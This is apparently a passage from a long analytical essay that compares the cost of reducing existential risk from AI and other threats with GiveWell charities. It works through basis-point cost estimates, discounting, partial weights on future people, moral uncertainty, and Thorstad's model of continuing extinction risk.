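The last column assumes 8 billion people are at risk. Shulman and Thornley's row has a range because the catastrophes they consider kill between five ninths of humanity and everyone.

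All of these except Jones's figure are below $340 billion, so the programmes would pass an American cost-benefit test that counts only living Americans at $10 million each. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, a basis point is worth about $52 billion to living Americans. Their own package still passes at that value, but Lewis's project doesn't. But for a donor, only the $125 estimate beats GiveWell's charities, and Greaves and MacAskill's falls short by a factor of two to four.

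The highest figure is more than 8,000 times the lowest, partly because the estimates were made for different purposes. Shulman and Thornley, like Greaves and MacAskill, deliberately chose low estimates of the risk reduction, while Jones started from the effect of spending an entire year's GDP. None of them was trying to estimate what the next $1 billion of AI safety work would achieve, which is what a donor needs to know. The $125 estimate is about that question, but it comes from a few lines in a comment.

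### What supports any of these figures

No measurement shows that AI safety work saves present lives more cheaply than the alternatives. NunoSempere goes through the ways of evaluating a charity and finds that the best ones are impossible here. A randomised trial would need many copies of the world, with safety work in some and none in others. Dividing the credit among everyone who contributed would need even more copies. Researchers could instead measure intermediate results, for example by comparing the careers of applicants a training programme barely accepted with those it barely turned down. This could show that the programme produces more safety researchers, but not that their work makes anyone safer.

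The remaining approach is to list the steps by which a project might reduce the risk and guess a probability for each. NunoSempere warns that a person who does this may fail to convince others and, with enough steps, may stop trusting the result themselves.

His own estimate is top-down. He guesses that the whole AI safety community has so far lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and that it has 300 to 10,000 members, who cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year each and have worked for three to seven years on average. This gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction. Even at the top of that range, AI safety would save present lives more cheaply than bed nets, but the range spans a factor of 700, and the most important input is a guess about an effect nobody has observed. He posted the piece in July 2026, but the work is several years old. SoGive, the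 charity adviser that commissioned it, suspected that the community was smaller, had achieved more and cost more per person than he assumed.

NunoSempere also proposes a ceiling on the cost of reducing risk. He imagines a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and lowers the risk from 100% to zero. That would cost about $3 billion per basis point, and he thinks anything more expensive is grossly inefficient. Shulman and Thornley's package, at $40 billion per basis point, is far above this ceiling. But the ceiling assumes that the risk starts at 100%. If it starts at 10%, the same project can remove only 1,000 basis points instead of 10,000, and the ceiling rises to $30 billion.

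Other figures in circulation are budgets, though they look like estimates of effectiveness. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, once valued a one-basis-point reduction in risk at $20 billion, according to NunoSempere. He reads this as the price at which risk reduction would beat global development work, which doesn't show whether anyone can buy it at that price. A widely used range of $100 million to $1 billion came from one forum user's gut feeling about the available grants, and at least one later set of estimates was worked backwards from it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has a calculator with illustrative default settings, in which spending $8 billion to $20 billion lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points. NunoSempere converts this to a few million dollars per basis point, but 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the correct range is $133 million to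 $333 million.

Hazem (2026), a university student choosing a career, made the most recent estimate in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* He assumes that every doubling of the field's total research effort removes 5% of the remaining risk. He took the idea from a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%, and he says nobody has measured the number. Depending on its value, he writes, the field might lower the risk by 0.03 percentage points or by 3.

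Hazem concludes that one additional early-career researcher does as much good as donating $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. That result counts about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. If only the 8 billion people alive now are counted, the figure falls to about $450,000 a year, which is still more than almost any graduate could donate. However, the inputs are unreliable. Hazem used a 0.75% risk of AI catastrophe and credited it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group. A member of the group then pointed out that its estimate was 25%. Hazem left the article unchanged and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

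His numbers also give a price for reducing the risk. He puts the field's total effort at roughly 15,000 researcher-years. At $150,000 per researcher-year, doubling that effort would cost $2.25 billion and remove 5% of a 0.75% risk, or 3.75 basis points. Removing one basis point would cost $600 million, or $18 million if the risk is 25%.

### If the work makes things worse

These prices hold only if safety work lowers the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, commented on Hazem's post that the hard part is having a positive impact at all. He thinks useless research does harm by taking up attention, and exaggerated claims of progress encourage false hope. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. NunoSempere adds that the community worried about AI helped found DeepMind,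 OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted less scrupulous imitators.

Each basis point of risk reduction costs more if the programme might do harm. If a programme has a 70% chance of lowering the risk and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected effect is 40% of what it would be if success were certain, so each basis point costs two and a half times as much. If a basis point costs $0.1 billion before allowing for harm, the chance of helping would have to fall to about 52% before bed nets became the better choice. If it costs $1 billion, the threshold is somewhere between 61% and 68%. Dickens would say that people shouldn't assume even that high a chance of helping unless they have a theory of why earlier work did harm and how to avoid repeating it.

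### What donors spend now

The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million in donations to AI safety in 2025 and about $1.8 billion planned for 2026. These totals are rough because many entries are guesses from public statements, and some money is counted twice when one fund gives to another. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The bulletin doesn't cover spending by AI companies and governments, for which no reliable total seems to exist.

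Spending on reducing AI risk has grown quickly. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on it in 2020, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Impatient_Longtermist puts the 2024 figure at just over $100 million. The apparent fivefold jump in 2025 is probably due in part to a broader definition of safety, because the number of people working in the field has grown more slowly. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022.

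GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* records $427 million in grants and other directed donations for the year, and GiveWell expects the grants aimed mainly at preventing deaths to save about 86,000 people. At GiveWell's usual costs, the $1.8 billion that donors plan to spend on AI safety in 2026 could save 330,000 to 510,000 people. To save as many people now alive in expectation, the AI work must lower the chance of extinction by 0.4 to 0.6 basis points. If the risk is 10%, that is roughly one two-thousandth of the risk. This seems a small reduction for a year's work by an entire field, though no one could tell afterwards whether the field had achieved it.

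Each additional dollar will also reduce risk by less. The 2025 grants come to about $500,000 per worker, over three times the salary cost used above. If an additional researcher-year costs that much, doubling the field's effort would cost $7.5 billion, and at Hazem's sceptical risk of 0.75%, reducing risk by a basis point would cost $2 billion. The next doubling would cost twice as much for slightly less effect, or about $4.2 billion per basis point, which is close to the upper end of what a donor should pay. At a 10% risk, even a fifth doubling, costing $120 billion, would save about as many lives per dollar as bed nets.

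Donors may reach these limits sooner than they expect. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a 2026 forecast, projects that $6.84 billion a year will eventually go to AI safety in the strict sense, nearly all of it from the OpenAI Foundation's shares and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. The forecast depends on when those shares can be sold and how much of the proceeds goes to safety. People may be scarcer than money by then. Hazem cites figures from MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, where applications grow by 80% a year but the number of people doing research grows by only 25%.

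### Does putting AI safety first require caring about future people?

If only present lives count, AI safety and bed nets are close enough that the ranking depends on numbers nobody can check. A donor could reasonably believe that AI safety is 40 times better, as the $125 estimate implies, or 20 times worse, as Lewis's estimate implies. If future people count equally and there will be 10¹⁶ of them, reducing existential risk by one basis point saves a trillion lives in expectation. Even at Jones's $840 billion, each life then costs less than a dollar, so the disagreement about effectiveness no longer changes how AI safety ranks against bed nets. A person who is confident that existential risk should come first is therefore probably counting future generations.

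Lewis thinks we should be suspicious if the cause that is best for the far future also turns out to be best for people alive today. The suspicion is fair, since people chose to work on preventing extinction mostly for the sake of the future, and it would be a convenient coincidence if that work also saved present lives more cheaply than charities GiveWell selected for that purpose. There is less reason for suspicion with AI than with most other threats, because many researchers expect the danger to arrive within the lifetimes of most people now alive.

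Short timelines also make bed nets less valuable. A toddler saved from malaria today gains little if an AI catastrophe comes a few years later, and if AI goes well and soon eliminates malaria, some of the children saved by nets would have survived without them. Hazem estimates that these possibilities reduce the value of a GiveWell donation by about a quarter, which raises the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to $5,400. The reduction would be much larger for someone certain that such AI will arrive within five years.

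The evidence is better for GiveWell's programmes than for AI safety. GiveWell describes the evidence for three of its four programmes as exceptionally strong, with many high-quality studies behind nets and malaria medicine. A donor who acts on the most impressive of several AI safety estimates will usually have picked one that is too favourable. A donor who cares about animals might fund neither. One of Lewis's critics cites an estimate that the cost of one life-year in Lewis's model could spare more than 100,000 animals from factory farming.

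The share of the risk that a donor must believe AI work can remove depends mostly on how large the risk is. To save as many present lives as GiveWell's charities would with the same money, $1 billion of AI work must lower the chance of extinction by 0.23 to 0.36 basis points. If the risk is 10%, that means removing about one part in 3,000 or 4,000 of it. Hazem quotes a 2023 report on a forecasting tournament in which experts put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3%, and forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%. The $1 billion would have to remove roughly a thousandth of the risk if the experts are right, and between 0.6% and 0.9% of it if the forecasters are. The forecasters' range is just under the 1% assumed both by Greaves and MacAskill and in the $125 estimate.

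## What if future people count for less, or only for a limited time?

Many people's views fall between the two calculations. They think future people matter, but less than living people, or they care about the next few centuries but not the next billion years. Two numbers can describe such a view. The weight, w, is how much a year of a future person's life counts compared with a year of a living person's life. The horizon, H, is the number of years from now after which nothing counts.

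Suppose that 8 billion people are alive at any time and that everyone now alive has 40 years left. The living then hold 320 billion life-years, out of 8 billion × H that people will live before the horizon. If a catastrophe would kill everyone today, the weighted life-years at stake are:

320 billion + w × (8 billion × H − 320 billion)

Dividing by 320 billion shows how many times larger the stakes are than in a present-lives calculation:

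1 + w × (H ÷ 40 − 1)

The formula works for any horizon of at least 40 years, and the break-even reduction falls by the same factor. The table applies it to the $10 billion programme, with each life valued at $10 million, or $250,000 per year of life. In the American column, the population stays at 340 million, and the first entry is the 3 in a million given earlier.

| Weight on future people | Horizon | Stakes compared with the living alone | Break-even reduction, Americans only | Break-even reduction, whole world |
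|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 1% | 1,000 years | 1.2 | 1 in 420,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 3.5 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 28 million |
| 10% | 100 years | 1.15 | 1 in 390,000 | 1 in 9 million |
| 10% | 1,000 years | 3.4 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 27 million |
| 10% | 10,000 years | 26 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 210 million |
| 100% | 100 years | 2.5 | 1 in 850,000 | 1 in 20 million |
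| 100% | 1,000 years | 25 | 1 in 8.5 million | 1 in 200 million |
| 100% | 10,000 years | 250 | 1 in 85 million | 1 in 2 billion |

Counting future people at full weight for 10,000 years still leaves the break-even probability far above the 1 in 10 trillion found by counting all future generations. With a constant population of 8 billion, we would have to count people for about 50 million years to reach that figure.

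Over long horizons, only the weight multiplied by the number of years matters, so a 10% weight for 10,000 years has about the same effect as full weight for 1,000. Future people can therefore outweigh the living even at a small weight, if the future counted is long enough. For future people to count no more in total than the living, the weight can be at most about 4% over 1,000 years, 0.4% over 10,000 years, and 1 in 25 million over a billion years.

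Counting future people at a reduced weight and for a limited time can still change a decision. In Jones's main case, the first $10 billion of safety spending lowers the risk by about 1 in a million, which isn't enough to justify the spending if only living Americans count. It is just enough if future people count at a 10% weight over 1,000 years.

### Discounting later lives

Pure time preference means counting a benefit less merely because it comes later, and it is only one reason for discounting. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), an earlier version of their paper on population models, Alexandrie and Eden point out that someone who gives equal weight to wellbeing at every date can still discount future consumption. If people get richer, an extra dollar will do less for them than it does for us. But a programme against extinction mainly provides years of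 life, and a year of life isn't worth less to a person because they are rich. Discounting the lives of future generations therefore needs some other justification.

Defenders of pure time preference can point out that nearly everyone's behavior shows a preference for having good things sooner. A government that respects its citizens' preferences might respect this one too. A constant discount rate also gives a finite answer without a sudden cut-off.

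If everyone alive today lives another 40 years and the population stays constant forever after, future people's share of the discounted total is 1 ÷ (1 + r)⁴⁰, where r is the yearly discount rate.

| Discount rate | Future people's share of the value | Stakes compared with the living alone | Break-even reduction, Americans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 25 | 1 in 8.7 million |
| 1% | 67% | 3.0 | 1 in 1 million |
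| 3% | 31% | 1.4 | 1 in 490,000 |
| 5% | 14% | 1.2 | 1 in 400,000 |

The last column keeps each living person at $10 million, since the VSL already reflects how people weigh their own later years. In reality, people are born and die continuously, so future people start to appear immediately. If remaining lifespans are spread evenly between zero and 80 years, future people's share of the value rises to 69% at a 1% discount rate and 38% at 3%. Under either assumption, living people account for most of the value at 3%, the lower of the two rates in American regulatory guidance, even though future generations continue forever.

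The 0.1% row has about the same effect as counting everyone fully for 1,000 years. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the Stern Review on climate change used the same rate for the chance that humanity dies out anyway. Discounting for that chance implies nothing about how much future people matter.

Moving from no discounting to a little matters far more than choosing between ordinary discount rates. A calculation for biological threats in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) shows this. It assumes that spending $250 billion to bring the world's health systems up to international standards for a century would remove 1% of the extinction risk. Following Matheny, it also assumes that 10 billion people would otherwise be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years.

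They estimate the risk in three ways. The first uses an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. On those figures, the spending saves a life-year for between 12.5 cents and $5 without discounting, $770 to $30,000 at a 1% discount rate, and $1,300 to $52,000 at 5%. Introducing a 1% rate raises the cost about 6,000 times, and going from 1% to 5% less than doubles it. The second increase is small partly because they also discount the programme's later costs. If the whole cost fell today, going from 1% to 5% would matter more, because the discounted total of all future life-years is five times smaller at 5%.

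At every one of these rates, a life-year costs less than the $100,000 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie treat as reasonable for healthcare in rich countries. Their other two estimates of the risk are much lower, and with those, discounting raises the cost above $100,000. A life-year costs at most $1,600 without discounting, but between $110,000 and $9.7 million at a 1% rate. So for someone who thinks a risk is very small, whether to discount future lives at all matters much more than whether the rate should be 1% or 5%.

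The main problem with pure time preference is that it compounds. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. At 3%, it counts as much as about 7 trillion. Hardly anyone who prefers a holiday this year to one next year would weigh strangers' lives this way. Impatience about our own pleasures is a strange basis for doing so, because we bear the gains and losses of that impatience ourselves, whereas people born in a thousand years have no say in it.

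### Special obligations to the next generations

Another reason to give future people partial weight is that we may owe more to people close to us. Parents give their own children priority over strangers, and citizens may owe their country's next generation something they don't owe people living in the year 5000. In practice, most policymakers are also responsible mainly for the current generation and the near future, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie note.

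On this view, the weight should fall from one generation to the next. If each successive 40 years of human life counts half as much as the 40 years before, all future generations together count exactly as much as the people alive today, and the American break-even reduction is 1.5 in a million. Jones's case with one future generation is a cruder version of the same idea that stops after one step.

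This reasoning works well for pollution or public debt, which affect how well our grandchildren will live but not whether they will exist. It is much weaker for extinction. Parents owe their child food and care, but few people think they owed it to the child to conceive it. Likewise, if extinction prevents later generations from existing, we have broken no obligation to them. Special obligations do cover children born before the catastrophe, but if it comes within ten years, including them raises the stakes only a little.

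One argument is that we owe humanity's survival to people alive today, many of whom want grandchildren or want their country to continue. This is a good reason to spend more on safety, but its strength depends on how much living people care about these things, and it gives no independent weight to the people who would be born.

### Doubt that the effects will last

The remaining argument for a short horizon is empirical. Someone who counts every future life fully may still doubt that anything a government does this decade will make a difference in a thousand years.

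Muñoz Morán uses "persistence" to mean how long a measure keeps a risk down. One of his examples is a law restricting the computing power available for AI, which a new government is expected to overturn after five years. A shield in space against asteroids might work for thousands of years. In one of his illustrations, extinction has a probability of 0.2229% a year, or about 20% over a century. A measure that halves the annual probability for five years lowers the risk over those years from about 1.1% to about 0.6%. If it lasted the whole century, it would lower the century's risk from about 20% to about 11%.

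Persistence in this sense affects the size of the risk reduction, but there is also doubt about what follows if the measure works. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a forum post, argues that avoiding extinction soon may add almost nothing to the probability of the astronomically valuable futures that dominate an all-generations calculation. The post contrasts the roughly one life its author has left to live with an expected future value of 1.4 × 10⁵² lives, and suggests that surviving the near term reveals very little about a future on that scale.

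But humanity can have a long future only if it survives the next few decades. If later dangers are independent of today's, a measure that makes humanity 1% more likely to survive this decade also makes it 1% more likely to reach the year 10,000. The gain disappears only if something later cancels it. This could realistically happen with a law that only delays a dangerous AI system by five years, because the same danger then arrives later. A technical method that makes such systems safer is less likely to be undone in this way, provided developers keep using it.

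Doubts of this kind can go into the formula as a probability. If there is a 10% chance that success now still matters over the next 1,000 years, and otherwise only the living benefit, the expected stakes are 3.4 times the present-lives figure, the same as with a 10% weight on future people. An analyst should include the doubt only once. Someone who gives future people a 10% weight because the effects may fade, and then also multiplies the risk reduction by 10% for the same reason, has in effect given them a weight of 1%.

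### Averaging over moral theories

People unsure whether to accept the total view or a person-affecting view can also arrive at a partial weight for future people by averaging a programme's value across moral theories, weighting each theory by how likely they think it is. Greaves and Ord (2017) study this method in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* and find it very plausible. They compare it to locking a bicycle, which is worthwhile even though the chance of theft on any given day may be under 5%, because turning a key takes so little effort. A moral theory that is probably false can justify precautions in the same way.

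Suppose someone gives the total view probability p and gives the remaining probability to the person-affecting view that leaves out all future people, which Greaves and Ord call presentism. The expected stakes are then 1 + p × (H ÷ 40 − 1) times the present-lives figure. This is the earlier formula with p in place of w, so the 10% rows of the first table also describe someone who gives the total view a 10% chance of being right.

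However, the method gives no reason for a horizon, and without one the total view dominates the result even if it is very unlikely to be right. If the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, a one in a million chance that the total view is right makes future people count for as much as 10 billion present lives, more than the 8 billion now alive. Averaging over discount rates has a similar effect. Someone who is 90% sure that the right rate is 3%, and gives a 10% chance to zero, would give people a weight of about 10% whether they live a thousand or a million years from now.

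Greaves and Ord show that this happens with many rival theories. In one case, they compare a population with the same population plus one person, whose life is good but below average. On the total view, the extra person's wellbeing is the same gain however many people there already are. On the average view, which ranks outcomes by their average wellbeing, adding the person is a loss, but the loss shrinks towards zero as the population grows. On presentism, it makes no difference. In a large enough population, the average across these theories favours adding the person, however unlikely the total view is. Greaves and Ord reach a similar result for a choice that makes present people slightly better off at some risk of extinction.

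The result depends on putting all the theories on one scale, which is difficult. Greaves and Ord imagine a choice between four people with an average wellbeing of 50 and sixteen people with an average of 25. The sixteen are better on the total view, by 400 to 200, while the four are better on the average view, by 50 to 25. For someone who thinks the two theories equally likely, the sixteen seem the better choice, because a gain of 200 outweighs a loss of 25. But the average view's scores could also be written as 50 million and 25 million, since its ranking and ratios would stay the same, and then the four would be the better choice.

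The total view and presentism assign the same value to an extra year for somebody already alive, so that year is a natural common unit, and the formula above uses it. Some philosophers prefer to rescale each theory's values so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same for every theory. If the only options are to fund the $10 billion programme or not, this rescaling removes the total view's advantage entirely, and the decision depends only on which side has more than half of the person's confidence.

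Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who would rather reject averaging than let their decisions depend on an improbable theory. One could try to avoid the problem by giving a low probability to any theory on which the stakes are enormous. That works against what they call a "hysterical" theory, a copy of an ordinary one in which everything is a million times more important. It is less convincing against the total view, on which the stakes are enormous only because each person counts once and there may be a great many people.

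The dominant theory may not favour survival. On a critical-level view, an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some fixed level. If we are confident enough that this level is high, the same averaging would imply that each new generation makes things worse, so future people would have negative weight. Greaves and Ord think this complication is unlikely to matter much in practice.

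### Parliaments, budgets and caps

The simplest way to stop an improbable theory from dominating is to follow the theory one finds most likely. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, and 10% confident in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism gets only 9%, so egoism is the most likely theory and this person must act selfishly despite being 90% sure that egoism is wrong.

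Newberry and Ord propose an imaginary parliament, an idea Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely the person deciding thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain, trade votes and propose compromises before voting. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so a majority can't simply ignore everyone else.

Suppose the $10 billion programme would lower the risk by 1 in a million, 90 delegates count only living Americans, and 10 hold the total view. Averaging across the two views favours the programme by a huge margin. In the parliament, the 90 delegates vote against it because they need a reduction of 3 in a million, and it has a 10% chance of passing without bargaining. The total view's delegates have 10 votes whether the future holds 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ lives.

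The delegates would probably do better by bargaining. Those who hold the total view care much more about extinction than about most other public spending, so they would give up their votes on roads or hospitals in return for a smaller or better-designed safety programme. A larger future makes them keener to trade, but what they can get is limited by the other votes they have to offer. They also need a smaller concession from a majority that already sees some value in reducing the risk. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* makes this point about its own results. If reducing extinction risk is good but not the best option on person-affecting views, it does better in a moral parliament than if it were worthless on those views, however large the person-affecting party is.

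Newberry and Ord acknowledge that their proposal is incomplete. The outcome depends on which motions come to a vote, which they leave to common sense and the ordinary rules of rational choice. Every voting system also has at least one serious theoretical defect. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson objects more generally to methods that don't compare value across theories, including following the most likely theory and some ways of rescaling them. Over a sequence of choices, such methods can lead a person to a course of action that is worse than the opposite course according to every theory they take seriously. Bargaining may help when the delegates can plan the whole sequence together, but governments rarely make decisions that way.

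A donor can divide money instead of votes. A donor with 10% confidence in the total view and a $10 billion budget would spend $1 billion on whatever is best for all generations and $9 billion on whatever is best for the living. The total view would then direct only a tenth of the budget, however many people the future may hold. Open Philanthropy has called its own version of this approach worldview diversification. The donor has to draw the boundaries between worldviews carefully, though, because splitting one view into two can change how much money each project receives.

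A cap on the value of the future is simpler still, but it has to apply after averaging across moral theories. Some theories have a cap built in. On the variable-value views that Greaves and Ord discuss, each extra person adds less value than the one before, and the total approaches a ceiling. But if someone has 90% confidence in such a view and 10% in the total view, the total view's uncapped value still dominates the average. A person who wants a limit on the final result could decide that future people together never count for more than the living, whatever any theory implies. The stakes can then at most double, and the American threshold can't fall below 1.5 in a million. At full weight, though, the future reaches that limit after 80 years, so this person has no reason to prefer a human future of 10,000 years to one that ends in 80.

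## How much does continuing extinction risk reduce the value of the future?

Someone who counts every future person fully still has to estimate how long humanity will last. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives require it to last a billion years, but even if it avoids one catastrophe, another may come in the next century. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, avoiding extinction this century gains only about five centuries on average. The stakes are then 12.5 times what people alive now stand to lose, instead of about 3 million times.

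### The value of surviving this century

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, works from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity reaches the end of it. The chance of surviving i centuries in a row is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is:

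v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20%, the whole future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If humanity were certain to survive this century, it would gain v for the century itself, and the centuries afterwards would still be worth v(1 − r) ÷ r. These add up to v ÷ r. A measure that lowers this century's risk by an absolute amount d has a probability d of making that difference, so:

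value of an absolute cut = d × v ÷ r

Removing a fraction f of the risk is an absolute cut of f × r. The r then cancels:

value of a relative cut = f × v

Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, and removing this century's risk altogether is worth one century of human life. Harris explains in *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, that when the risk is high, there is less to save because the future is likely to be short, but when it is low, halving it changes the probability of survival very little.

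With 8 billion people alive at any time, a century contains 800 billion life-years, while people alive now have about 320 billion left. An absolute cut in risk is therefore worth 800 ÷ (320 × r), or 2.5 ÷ r, times as much when all generations count as when only people alive now do. The table applies this ratio to the $10 billion programme, with each life again worth $10 million.

| Risk in every century | Centuries gained by surviving this one | Stakes compared with the living alone | Break-even reduction, Americans only | Break-even reduction, whole world |
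|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 12.5 | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 100 | 250 | 1 in 85 million | 1 in 2 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1 in 850 million | 1 in 20 billion |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 25,000 | 1 in 8.5 billion | 1 in 200 billion |

A constant 20% risk of extinction per century has the same effect as counting everyone for 500 years and nobody afterwards. It works like a discount rate of about 0.22% a year.

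If this century's extinction risk is 20% instead of 1%, cutting it by a tenth saves 20 times as many expected life-years among people alive today, 6.4 billion instead of 0.32 billion. When all generations are counted, it saves 80 billion in both cases. So, on this model, the more likely someone thinks extinction is, the less they need to count future generations to justify spending on safety.

Growth could change this, because later centuries may hold more people or better lives. Thorstad tries several rates, which give these stakes compared with the living alone:

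| Value of the Nth century from now | 20% risk per century | 1% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Same as this century | 12.5 | 250 |
| N times this century | 63 | 25,000 |
| N² times | 560 | 5 million |
| N³ times | 7,600 | 1.5 billion |

Growth adds far more value when the risk is low, because humanity is more likely to survive to benefit from it. The N³ row represents settlers spreading from Earth in every direction at a steady speed, and Thorstad points out that the expansion would have to begin soon. With exponential growth, the model can give the future infinite value. At a 20% risk, this happens if each century is worth 25% more than the last, which takes growth of only 0.22% a year. Thorstad replies that nobody expects exponential growth to last forever. If world income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

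Longer-lasting protection helps less than one might expect. Eliminating all risk for the next ten centuries is worth ten centuries. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century forever is worth only five ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45 centuries.

### What this does to published estimates

Thorstad identifies three errors in earlier calculations of the value of reducing existential risk. One is to treat the risk over humanity's whole future as if a single generation could lower it. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, the risk has to stay at about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists estimate for this century. Later generations would have to keep the risk that low, and people alive now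 can't make them do so. If our generation faces a 10% risk, 100,000 later generations would have to face none to bring the average down to one in a million.

Thorstad recalculates several estimates of how many people will ever live, using a constant risk in each century.

| Scenario | Original estimate | 20% risk | 1% risk | 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, one billion people on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 4 billion | 100 billion | 1 trillion |
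| Greaves and MacAskill, Earth | 10¹⁴ | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, Solar System | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Greaves and MacAskill, Milky Way without digital minds | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

If the continuing extinction risk is 20%, Bostrom's scenario contains fewer future people than are alive today. If it is 1%, the $10 billion programme has to reduce AI risk by 1 in 100 million to break even, up from 1 in 10 trillion.

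The values in the last two rows are still enormous, but only because Thorstad makes the generous assumption that the population is spread evenly over time, as if the galaxy were already full. If filling the galaxy takes a million years, then at a 1% risk per century the chance of surviving that long is about 2 in 10⁴⁴, and the galactic population adds less than one expected life. At a 0.1% risk the chance is 1 in 22,000, which still leaves more than 10²³ expected lives. Estimates that include space settlement are therefore extremely sensitive to the long-run risk.

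Ignoring background risk overstates the value of measures that target only one of several dangers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for biosecurity assumes that humanity lasts about 10,000 more centuries if no biological catastrophe occurs. A constant 20% risk per century from all sources shortens that to five centuries, so each life-year costs 2,000 times as much to save as they estimated. With a 1% risk, it costs 100 times as much as they estimated.

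At a 20% total risk, the cost per life-year rises from between 12.5 cents and $5 to between $250 and $10,000 using the survey's estimates of biological risk. (Thorstad's upper figure is $1,000 because he enters the survey's lower estimate as 0.5% instead of 0.05%.) Using the lowest of the three estimates of biological risk, it rises from $31–$1,600 to $60,000–$3.1 million. Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. He also gives lower costs for a programme that reduces biological risk by 1% in every future century, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion pays for only one century.

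The remaining error is to assume that the population will grow to fill the space available. Birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, and most rich countries have been below replacement level for decades. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. At that rate, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. If we count 30 billion of them along with the 8 billion people alive now, the $10 billion programme breaks even at 1 in 38 million. The threshold for the living alone is less than five times higher.

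Thorstad doubts that groups with many children will eventually make up most of the population and reverse its decline, because fertility is falling quickly in those groups too and children often don't copy their parents' family size. He also doubts that space settlers would fill new planets at once. In a model by Christian Tarsney, humanity expands at a tenth of the speed of light, and a long-term programme does more good than global health spending if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. If settlers spend a thousand years developing each new system before they move on, as Thorstad assumes, the risk must be below about 0.15% a century.

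Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that these corrections are small compared with the numbers they correct. If the starting figure is 10⁵² people and there is only a 1% chance that people will try to fill the space available, the expected population is still 10⁵⁰. The blogger is right that a population projection can't by itself rule out a huge future. Digital minds make that future easier to imagine, since their designers could give them a desire to expand that humans lack. As Thorstad observes, anyone who relies on this possibility may have to put the safety of digital populations ahead of the safety of human ones.

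### The time of perils

All the low figures in the first table are based on the assumption that the risk never falls. Many people who think the risk is high today expect it to fall. The time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, but will be fairly safe if it survives the next few centuries.

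If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century afterwards, surviving this century gains 10,000 centuries on average, and the stakes are again 25,000 times those of the living. The effect depends on how long the danger lasts. If it lasts N centuries at risk r and then falls to s, an absolute cut of d this century is worth:

d × v × { [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] ÷ r + (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (1 − s) ÷ s }

The first term in the curly brackets is the value of the dangerous centuries and never exceeds 1 ÷ r. The second is the value of the safe ones, multiplied by the chance of getting through the rest of the dangerous period. With r at 20%, the stakes compared with the living alone are:

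| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| This century only | 250 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 2 centuries | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 5 centuries | 110 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 centuries | 44 | 350 | 3,400 |
| 20 centuries | 16 | 48 | 370 |
| 50 centuries | 12.5 | 12.5 | 13 |

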